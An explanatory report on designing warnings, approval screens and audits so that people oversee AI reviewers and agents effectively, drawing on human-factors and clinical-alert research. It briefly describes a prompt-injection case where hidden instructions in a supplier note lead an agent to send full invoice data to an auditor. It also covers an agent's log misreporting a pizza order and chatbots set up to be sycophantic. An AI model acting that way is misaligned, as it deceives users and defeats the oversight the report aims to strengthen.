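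A hard stop on merges would cause the same problem during an outage, when the blocked change may be the fix. The team could let a second engineer lift the block, but only if one is always available. Even in Philadelphia, where clinicians could phone the pharmacy, some patients waited three days.

### Thinking before accepting an AI's advice

Many AI systems offer an answer rather than a warning, and a person can accept it without thinking it through. Cognitive forcing functions make people think when they make a decision. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in *To trust or to think* (2021) that these measures can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend two for people who supervise AI agents: recording their own view before seeing the AI's, and choosing whether and when to see the AI's output. They also warn that people may dislike systems that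 reduce over-reliance, which is a problem for any team whose members can switch the feature off.

As with reviewing before the AI does, people who record a view first may be reluctant to change their minds afterwards. A fair test would therefore have to count both the correct and the wrong advice that people reject.

A lighter approach prompts people to check particular claims as they read. KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes a tool that adds checkpoints to individual sentences in an AI's search answers. The checkpoints are based on common patterns of error, and they suggest what to verify without giving a verdict. Sixteen people who tried the tool became significantly better at filtering out distorted claims, but they needed more time and effort than with a tool in which an AI judged the claims. Such a small study can't show whether people would keep following the checkpoints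 after a few weeks.

### Approvals that state the consequence

Careful thought doesn't help much when an approval request leaves out what matters, as in the earlier example of running "python3 setup.py". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

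The researchers built an approval screen that quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action and its combined effect. In their example, the screen shows that the attachment contains data built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, and the user can open the records behind the statement. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

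| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

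Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The last two screens contained identical information, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People using it decided somewhat faster than those reading the log. It gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests on each screen.

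No screen required people to type a reason or wait. They spent longer on the fuller screens because there was more to read, and this kind of friction is less burdensome than one that demands effort regardless of content.

However, half the requests in the study were unsafe, while very few would be in ordinary use. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and take nearly five extra hours in total. That is worthwhile if an unsafe action means leaking customer data, but not if it means misnaming a file. People would probably also read less carefully after seeing hundreds of harmless consequences.

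The screen can be only as accurate as the software that traces where the data came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it missed one, the user would see a plausible statement that omits the crucial fact, and might trust it more than a bare request. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk of automation bias and call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong summaries.

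### Where to ask for a reason

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people answer short questions before high-stakes approvals, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A colleague who has to answer that question about the login change might realise they are assuming the tests cover expired passwords, and check. The case for asking is that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful analysis in the middle of a task, so the system should prompt the switch. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposals on research into automation and human attention, but they don't report a trial of these questions with people supervising agents.

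The main objection is that every answer takes attention from something else. Suppose the AI reviewer in the earlier example, which raises 116 warnings, required a written reason for each one, and each reason took 30 seconds. Writing them would take the team 58 minutes, enough time to check about six warnings properly. Of those reasons, 98 would concern false alarms. These could help the tool's builders reduce future false alarms, but would do little to help the colleague find the 18 real defects. After a few dozen, the colleague might paste in the same sentence each time or have an AI assistant write the reasons.

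Mitchell and colleagues partly anticipate this. They call expert attention a scarce resource and recommend saving it for decisions that need human judgement and automating the other checks. They also suggest grouping related actions for review and removing productivity targets that reward quick approval. Such targets give reviewers a reason to answer any question as briefly as the box allows.

If a team asks for reasons only for dismissing findings about authentication, payments or deleted data, each person might write a few reasons a month. A second engineer could then read them all before the changes go live, which would make whoever dismissed a finding accountable to someone who can spot a bad reason.

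## What the warning says: severity, explanation and length

A team that asks for written reasons only when someone dismisses a serious finding needs a way to tell which findings are serious, and that depends on what the warning says. Warnings that appear in the same box and the same place can contain a severity label, a general caution, an explanation, a recommended fix, or several paragraphs combining all four.

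### Severity levels

Hospitals have long sorted drug alerts by severity, a practice called tiering. In 2009 Paterno and others compared two hospitals whose prescribing software checked for drug interactions. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that tiered alerts and 34% at the one that didn't.

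Clinicians almost never accept all alerts of a given kind. Even the near-hard stop that Strom and colleagues tested in Philadelphia succeeded only 57% of the time. The 100% rate at the first hospital suggests that its software blocked the most dangerous orders outright, in which case the rate is due more to the blocking than to the label. The two hospitals may also differ in many other ways.

*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts still considered tiering alerts by severity one of the most important ways to reduce overriding, although there was no agreement in the literature on how many levels to use or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration uses two, "critical" and "significant", while another proposal has five. The experts thought severity should reflect the risks and benefits of a drug pair for the particular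 patient, which the companies that write the alerts rarely know. One expert argued that an interaction deserves a higher rating when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. By the same logic, a moderate flaw with a one-line fix could deserve a higher severity label than one that would take a month to repair.

A severity label helps people choose what to read only if the tool uses it selectively. Take the earlier AI reviewer, which raises 116 warnings, 18 of them about serious defects, and suppose it labels them in one of two ways:

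| | "Critical" used sparingly | "Critical" used for most findings |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings with the label | 20 | 90 |
| Serious defects among them | 14 | 17 |
| Share of labelled warnings that are right | 70% | 19% |
| Serious defects among the other warnings | 4 of 96 | 1 of 26 |

A colleague with time to check 20 critical warnings would find 14 serious defects under the first policy and about four under the second. The second policy leaves fewer serious defects without the critical label, so its builder could still describe it as safer. Builders have some reason to move toward the second policy, because a customer whose service goes down will remember that the tool labelled the problem minor. Teams can check for this shift by comparing how often critical findings and other findings turn out to be serious.

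### Generic notices and specific warnings

Many chatbots display a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice as readily as students who saw no warning. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

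More targeted information did better. Cabrera and others told people where an AI system tended to fail, and this improved their error-checking on three kinds of task. An equivalent for code review would be a note that the tool often misreads functions that depend on other files. Blanchard and colleagues caution that few experiments measured whether people became doubtful or checked anything. Most recorded only whether people followed the AI's answer, so the steps leading to that decision are largely guesswork.

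Organisations may also post general notices to limit their liability, but these seem to offer little protection. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

A specific warning can fail too. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to be sycophantic, meaning that it treated whatever the person had done as reasonable. Some people saw no label. Others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation, stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this harms relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's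 effect in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Banner | Seemed objective | Would use it again | Believed they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| May wrongly agree | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| May wrongly agree, with harms | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two specific banners significantly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed their opinion of their own conduct. The researchers concluded that such labels may offer a false sense of protection.

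That conclusion slightly overstates the results. The effects on belief in being right were only slightly smaller than some of the effects on opinions of the chatbot. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and only one of the four results for the specific banners in the last two columns was precise enough to rule out a benefit of that size. The banners may have had a small effect on influence, but certainly not a large one.

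Warnings worked much better against political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. A short warning beforehand cut the change in their views by about half, though this was only around two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

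The "general" warning in these experiments was much more informative than "AI can make mistakes", so this result may not contradict the case for specific warnings. The warning said that a chatbot can be instructed to persuade people and may present only one side of an issue. Every chatbot in the experiments did this, so the warning described the failure accurately and people could look for it in each message. Resisting flattery may be harder because people have to doubt a favourable judgment of themselves.

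Orchinik and Rand found that people were less persuaded, but their trust in AI did not fall significantly. The sycophancy labels lowered trust but had little or no effect on how much the AI influenced people. Asking developers whether a notice has made them more careful is therefore a poor test of whether it works. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it tested warnings about manipulative tactics in AI conversations. One warning shown during the conversation made people less likely to go along with the AI, but they did not flag more manipulation or report being more aware of it.

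People can also do the safe thing without understanding the danger. Adrienne Porter Felt and her colleagues at Google reported in 2015 that their redesign of Chrome's warning about website certificates raised adherence much more than comprehension. The new design made the safe choice the prominent one. Like the antibiotic alert, this approach suits warnings that are nearly always right.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

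Research on AI explanations suggests that explaining a finding often helps people less than expected in telling good warnings from bad ones. Romeo and Conti warn in their review that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Citing sources, by contrast, reduced reliance on wrong answers.

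*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) suggests a reason for the difference. A person given an AI's answer can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone, and they choose by weighing effort against the likely benefit. An explanation that takes as much effort to follow as doing the task doesn't change that choice, but one that makes checking easier should reduce over-reliance. The researchers tested this with mazes, where following a marked path can be much quicker than finding one.

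In the earlier example, a ten-minute check was worth doing only if a defect would waste more than about 65 minutes. If the explanation includes a one-minute test of whether the warning is right, the threshold falls to about six and a half minutes, and checking all 116 warnings takes about two hours instead of 19. Three paragraphs on why authentication matters would add reading time without lowering the threshold.

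An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of an AI agent that browses the web. In the first, people used an existing display that listed and summarised the agent's steps. They found it long and repetitive, and missed small errors with large consequences. One person asked for a pizza and ended up with garlic puffs and fries in the order as well. The person believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

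The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But a reasonable process can still produce a wrong answer, and a display that emphasises the process gives people a reason to stop checking.

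For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it (by about 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, and saving time is useful in itself. But the extra confidence is a problem if it leads reviewers to approve changes alone when they would otherwise have asked for a second opinion.

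Listing assumptions still seems a good idea for code findings, because an assumption is often quick to test. A colleague who reads that a change is safe "as long as every caller checks the expiry date" can search for callers that don't.

### Flagging a problem or recommending a fix

Many AI reviewers explain a problem and also propose corrected code. A chess experiment gives some idea of the possible drawbacks. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, at INSEAD, the Wharton School and the University of Pennsylvania, had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked the same moments as critical without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players had no help.

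Action signals led players to a better move when they appeared, but players then did worse on the moves that followed. Attention signals, which only marked important moments, helped less at first but also improved later moves. Both were better than no help. Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but helped weaker players less.

The researchers believe that being given the move disrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. But players also took longer over the later moves, which doesn't look like reduced effort. Perhaps the best move led to positions the players would never have chosen and didn't understand. A developer who applies a suggested fix to the login code could face the same difficulty when they next change that code.

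The chess results also make recommendations look more useful than they would be in code review, because the tool's moves were extremely reliable. AI reviewers are wrong more often, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment frequently followed wrong suggestions. A wrong fix can break working code, whereas a wrong attention signal mostly wastes time. An experienced colleague probably needs only the location and the problem, with the proposed fix one click away. Someone new to the code may need to see the fix immediately, as weaker chess players did, and so may anyone repairing a live service in a hurry.

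### Labels on AI-written code

Some teams also label the code itself as AI-written, hoping people will read it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

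People looked at the labelled passages for longer, spending about 15 more seconds (60%) on a complex 25-line passage, but the label made little difference on very short ones. The length of their eye movements did not change. Short movements suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so the researchers concluded that people spent more time on the code without reading it more thoroughly.

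Eye-movement length is a limited measure of thoroughness, because reading the same lines twice at the same pace is more thorough but doesn't change the length of the eye movements. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them people found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but that was only a correlation.

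The prompt may have mattered more than the label. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt, some to understand the code and others to check that the code did what the prompt asked. Twelve said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI looked for poor style, while those who distrusted it looked for faulty logic. Relying on the label to prevent outages is risky because it may lead some reviewers to pay less attention to logic.

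Developers disagree about such labels. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, one developer said they would check every condition in code they knew a person had written. Another said disclosure prompted them to ask whether the change should exist, and others found it of no practical use. When AI has helped with nearly every change, the label doesn't help reviewers tell changes apart, just as a "critical" tag doesn't when most findings have one. A note about what the author asked the AI for and what they checked would still help.

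This differs from labelling the source of a finding, which helped second readers correct errors in the mammogram study by Sossavi and colleagues.

### How long a finding should be

Developers often find AI comments too long. *Level Up!* reports a survey that 2,590 people at one large software company answered in the summer of 2026. Of those asked, 53% said AI comments were overly verbose or complex at least half the time, 42% said they saw nitpicking comments that often, and 39% said there were too many comments.

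However, respondents wanted other improvements more than shorter comments. About a quarter had told their AI reviewer to change the length, tone or format of its comments, but very few ranked this among the most helpful steps they had taken. They rated running several review passes or several agents much more highly. That fits their most common complaint, that AI comments missed important issues (54% said this happened at least half the time). The survey recorded what people said about long comments but didn't measure whether they read short ones more carefully.

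At 240 words a minute, 116 findings of 200 words each take about 97 minutes to read, and findings of 40 words take about 19. The shorter version saves about 77 minutes, enough for seven more ten-minute checks. But if it leaves out how to verify the problem, and each check takes a minute longer as a result, the team loses 116 minutes, more than it saved. The best words to cut are those that don't help the reader decide whether to check a finding or carry out the check.

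### Rewriting a finding

Here is an invented finding about the login change, in a style that anyone who has used an AI reviewer will recognise:

> This change modifies the authentication flow, which is a critical part of the application. The new logic is cleaner and generally follows best practice, but changes of this kind can introduce unexpected behaviour in edge cases, and the service may not handle some credentials as intended. Consider reviewing the validation logic carefully, adding more comprehensive tests and confirming that the code still meets all relevant security requirements. Replacing the current condition with a shared helper function may also improve maintainability. AI-generated findings may contain errors.

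A better version takes 38 words instead of 85:

> Critical: expired passwords still work. Line 42 of login.py compares the expiry date with the account's creation date instead of today's date. To check, log in to the test server as expired-user. The login should fail but succeeds.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that experts often dismiss warnings they understand but consider unimportant, so the warning states the consequence first. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people also approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed the relevant facts. The colleague can see what is at stake from "expired passwords still work", whereas "unexpected behaviour in edge cases" could describe almost any change.

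The line number directs the colleague's attention to one place, as the attention signals did in chess, and saves them a search. They can check the comparison of the two dates by reading a single line. The argument by Vasconcelos et al. supports including the test, as do the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which people ignored far fewer alarms when they could compare them with the underlying data.

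The revised comment omits the closing disclaimer because general notices of that kind have little effect. It also omits the praise, which gives the colleague a reason to relax just before the problem appears. The suggestion about a helper function may be sound, but it belongs in a separate comment with a lower severity label. Here it would give the author something easy to fix while the defect remained. The evidence for leaving out a proposed fix is weaker because it comes mainly from chess, and a team with many new developers might reasonably include one.

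Nobody seems to have tested a complete rewrite like this against the original. The short version also sounds more certain, which could make a false finding more persuasive. An AI's account of its own work can be wrong, as it was about the pizza order, so the colleague should run the test rather than trust the statement that the login succeeds. If another part of the program already rejects expired passwords, the login will fail and the colleague can dismiss the finding within a minute. With the long version, they would have to read the login code to tell what the finding was about.

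## What logs and planted tests show about a human reviewer's attention

A colleague can dismiss that rewritten finding within a minute after running its test or without reading it at all, so a quick dismissal doesn't show which happened. Most review tools also record details such as when a warning appeared and how long it stayed open. These records are much better evidence that someone didn't read a warning than that they did.

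### What each signal can rule out

| Signal | What it can rule out | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Warning displayed | Reading, if the warning never appeared | That anyone looked at it |
| Warning opened | Reading the hidden text, if it stayed closed | That the person read past the first line |
| Dwell time | Reading, if the time is too short for it | Reading, if the time is long enough |
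| Time to dismissal | A fresh check, if the time is too short for one | That the person spent the time on the warning |
| Override rate | That people act on most warnings, if the rate is high | That they were careless |
| Stated reason | An accurate reading, if the reason contradicts the finding | That the reason is true or considered |
| Later change to the work | A fix, if the problem is still there | That the warning prompted the change |
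| Gaze | Reading, if the eyes never reached the text | Understanding |

The meaning of each log entry depends on how the tool defines the event it records. A tool may count a warning as displayed when it sends the page, even if the warning is far below the point where the reader stopped scrolling. A record that a section stayed closed shows that the reader didn't see the text only if the same text wasn't also sent by email.

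Dwell time is easiest to interpret when it is very short. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word finding takes 50 seconds to read. A colleague who opens it and approves the change two seconds later has had time to read about eight words, so they can't have read the finding on that visit. A two-minute visit is long enough to read the finding twice, but the colleague may have been answering a message.

A quick dismissal can be correct, since a reviewer who has rejected the same comment on nine other files may recognise the tenth in a second. Many dismissals together are more informative than one. If a reviewer takes about six seconds to close a finding whether it has 40 words or 200, they are probably deciding from the heading. That may be sensible for comments about variable names, but it's a poor way to judge a claim about authentication.

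### 1.2 seconds per claim

A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna centres on how long its doctors spent on each claim. Cigna's PxDx system (for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims where the two don't match under Cigna's coverage rules. A company doctor then signs off on the denial. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

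An average can hide a lot of variation, but an average this low leaves little room for it. Because nobody can spend less than zero seconds on a claim, the share of claims that received at least t seconds has an upper limit:

share given at least t seconds ≤ 1.2 / t

Doctors can have spent at least 30 seconds on no more than 4% of the claims, and at least two minutes on no more than 1%. If the figure is accurate, they can have studied the patient's file for only a small fraction of these claims, though they may have glanced at the codes.

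Cigna calls the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients, but offers no alternative. It says its medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Shortly after the original article, Cigna sent ProPublica four examples of what it considered misleading or missing information, and none concerned the time per claim.

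In a public statement, Cigna added that the process automatically pays 94% of the claims it covers, applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and matches codes without using AI. Much of this defence concerns whether the denials were correct, which can't be judged from dwell time because a computer can compare two codes without a doctor's help. Dwell time is evidence about whether a doctor made the decision. A doctor's involvement matters when the codes leave something out. In ProPublica's main example, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test and rejected the patient's appeal, but an outside doctor who reviewed the medical record found the test justified.

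The judge in the lawsuit has also treated the doctor's role as a separate issue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Cigna argued that it had followed health plans that require a medical director to decide, because its doctors used the algorithm. The judge found that the plans' wording doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling let part of the case continue but didn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. On October 30, 2026, the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

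### Busy, confident and wrong

People can also spend several minutes checking an AI's work and still miss the problem, which is much harder to detect from a log. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that an automatic check caught in two others, and contained a silent defect that the check missed in the remaining two. The instructions explained that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

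The researchers separated three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements or running the code on their own examples. Effective oversight means they found and fixed the defect.

| What people did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
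| Tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28 (39%). A log of activity would have shown extra checking in 92% of the tasks.

In one task, the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer could expose this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five of the 71 tasks, people produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, much like the people in Manzey's simulation who looked at a reading without taking it in.

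People's confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had fixed the silent defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. After three tasks, the researchers showed everyone their results. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but average confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. Detection also varied by task, from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the easiest. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects that people fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. But they were useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, so they wouldn't help a manager compare two colleagues.

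Time looked like a better guide, since people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But some of the extra time was probably spent repairing the defect after they found it. Pauses in typing also took up a larger share of the successful tasks, though people may have been waiting for the agent to correct its code.

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. Across all silent-defect tasks, people averaged 147 fixations a minute when they succeeded and 167 when they failed, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't reliably separate success from failure either. All these measurements were averages over whole tasks, and a record of whether someone looked at the faulty line might be more useful.

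The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, so people working on their own code may succeed more than 39% of the time. The gap between activity and success would be a problem whatever the success rate.

### When an override rate measures the alert

Override rates are easy to collect and tempting to read as a measure of diligence. But even someone who checks every warning perfectly will override all the false ones, so their override rate is

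1 − PPV

where PPV is the share of warnings that are right. For the AI reviewer in the earlier example, with a PPV of 15.5%, a perfect reviewer would override 84.5% of warnings and someone who never read one would override 100%. If only 2% of warnings were right, the two rates would be 98% and 100%. The worse the tool, the less its override rate reveals about the people who use it.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of what to do with a high override rate. The Mayo Clinic's hospitals generated 51.1 million alert events in the first half of 2023. About 93% were passive or never displayed, which left 3.7 million interruptions from roughly 1,500 different alerts. The team excluded alerts about drug interactions and drug allergies, sorted the rest by how often staff had taken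 no action, and found that 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the others.

The team took the list to a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, who put most of the blame on the alerts. The most overridden alert, at 99%, warned doctors that nobody had verified a patient's medications. Pharmacists do part of that job, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. An alert about suicidal thoughts had a 98% override rate. Diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term record triggered it, even if the patient had come to hospital for another reason, and it gave nurses no action to take. Four of the eight alerts with steadily high override rates existed mainly to satisfy regulations.

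Overrides of another alert rose sharply in April 2023, most of them at one site, though the alert's software hadn't changed. The alert told staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Focus groups traced the rise to the end of universal masking. The alert was originally meant for infection control administrators, but it was now interrupting bedside nurses, many of whom were new and thought this monitoring was someone else's job. The team recommended showing it silently, and only to the administrators. A manager who saw only the override rate might have sent the nurses for training instead.

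The panel's explanations were expert opinion, and nobody tested whether staff had read the alerts before closing them. Some may well have stopped reading, but even the most careful staff would often override an alert that appears before they can act on it.

A team can learn about its reviewers by comparing colleagues who receive the same alert in the same setting. If nine engineers accept about a fifth of the authentication warnings on similar code and a tenth engineer accepts none, the tool is unlikely to be the cause, but the tenth engineer could know the code better. To find out, the team needs warnings and changes for which somebody already knows the right answer.

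### Planting a known problem

A planted test is one whose right answer is known in advance. Airport security uses a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners don't know which bags will have one. If they flag the bag, they see a message confirming that they caught a test, and if they let it through, they see a message saying they missed it. Because the weapon is only an image, the screener still has to judge the real bag.

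A team with an AI reviewer could plant three kinds of item, depending on which error it wants to measure:

| What the team plants | Correct response | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A defect with no warning | Find the defect | Omission error |
| A defect with a correct warning | Act on the warning | Ignoring a correct warning |
| Sound code with a wrong warning | Reject the warning | Commission error |

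These need separate scores. A colleague may act on every correct warning and still miss every defect that the AI leaves unmarked.

The first step in a planted test is to choose realistic defects. A team's own past failures are a good source, especially defects that reached users, because those got past an earlier review. Using only defects that reviewers once caught would make the test too easy. An engineer who won't be tested should adapt each defect to current code and confirm that a careful reader could find it from what appears on the review page.

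The team then inserts the problems at random. If the person running the tests picks the changes, they may favour quiet afternoons or small pull requests, and the results won't show how people perform when they have six other reviews waiting. To test whether people catch defects the AI reviewer hasn't flagged, the team also has to stop it from commenting on the planted defect.

Before the first test, the team should decide what counts as a catch. A comment that expired passwords still work should count, but a refusal to approve because the variable names are unclear probably shouldn't, even though it keeps the defect out. The team also needs to record how often reviewers object to ordinary changes, because someone who objects to everything will catch every planted defect but also stop the team's work.

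A planted defect is harder to remove safely in software than at an airport, because it is real code that someone could merge. Anthropic avoided this danger in its tester study by changing only the text on the screen. A code review tool could do the same by displaying an altered line while the repository keeps the original. Otherwise, the team could plant the defect in a copy that can't be merged, even if the colleague approves it. After the test, the original change still needs a review, because the colleague judged an altered version.

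Finally, the person should learn quickly what the defect was, where it was and whether they caught it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, detection nearly doubled after participants saw their results. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it targeted the right risks. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Feedback may also make the job more bearable. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference, even after the researchers improved the interface. With planted tests, they would have learned whether they were noticing errors, but not whether their corrections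 improved the assistant.

### What 12 catches out of 20 can show

Suppose a colleague catches 12 of 20 planted defects. Their catch rate is 60%, but 20 tests are few, and luck could have moved the result a long way. The Wilson method gives a range for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the centre of the interval is 58.4% and the margin is 19.7 percentage points, so the colleague's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The 143 catches among Anthropic's 1,053 testers give a narrower interval of about 12% to 16%.

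Narrowing the colleague's margin of error to ten percentage points would take about 90 tests. At one test a week, that would take nearly two years, and both the colleague and the AI reviewer will have changed by then. A team of ten people who each get a test every two weeks would reach 90 in about 18 weeks. Planted tests are therefore much better suited to judging a team, or to comparing two ways of displaying warnings, than to judging one person.

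Rankings are especially unreliable. If 20 equally skilled colleagues each catch 60% of defects in the long run, then after 20 tests each, the luckiest will typically have caught about 16 and the unluckiest about 8. A manager looking at those scores would wrongly conclude that one was excellent and the other had a serious problem.

The simple interval also assumes that each test is independent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the study of a simulated day with an AI agent mentioned earlier, people who answered ordinary permission prompts stopped 142 of 238 actions that went beyond what they had authorised. Treating these as 238 separate tests gives an interval of 53% to 66%. But the prompts went to only 34 people, who saw seven each, and a careful person is likely to do well on several. The effective number of tests is roughly

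n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of tests per person and ρ is how closely one person's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.2, the 238 prompts would be worth about 108 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 50% to 68%.

A catch rate can also help a team estimate how many real defects it is missing. If colleagues catch 60% of planted defects and found six real ones in the same period, there were probably about ten real defects, and four got through. If the catch rate comes from only 20 planted defects, its uncertainty alone means that anywhere from about two to nine real defects could have got through. This estimate works only if the planted defects are about as hard to find as the real ones.

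### Why people may do better on a test than at work

That last condition is difficult to meet. Dissanayake and colleagues chose six silent defects for similar short tasks, and some were much harder to find than others, though pilot tests had given no sign of this. A team could judge its reviewers excellent or very poor depending on whether the defects it happened to plant were like the easiest or the hardest of the six. A confidence interval doesn't account for this problem, because it reflects only chance variation in the sample. Reusing the same set of defects over time is safer, since a change in the catch rate then can't come from a change in the mix.

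Planting defects also makes them more common, which gives colleagues more reason to keep looking. In the earlier example, the AI reviewer left 884 changes unflagged, and two of them contained serious defects. Planting 20 more would raise the rate from one in 442 changes to about one in 40, so the test would probably overstate how many defects colleagues usually catch.

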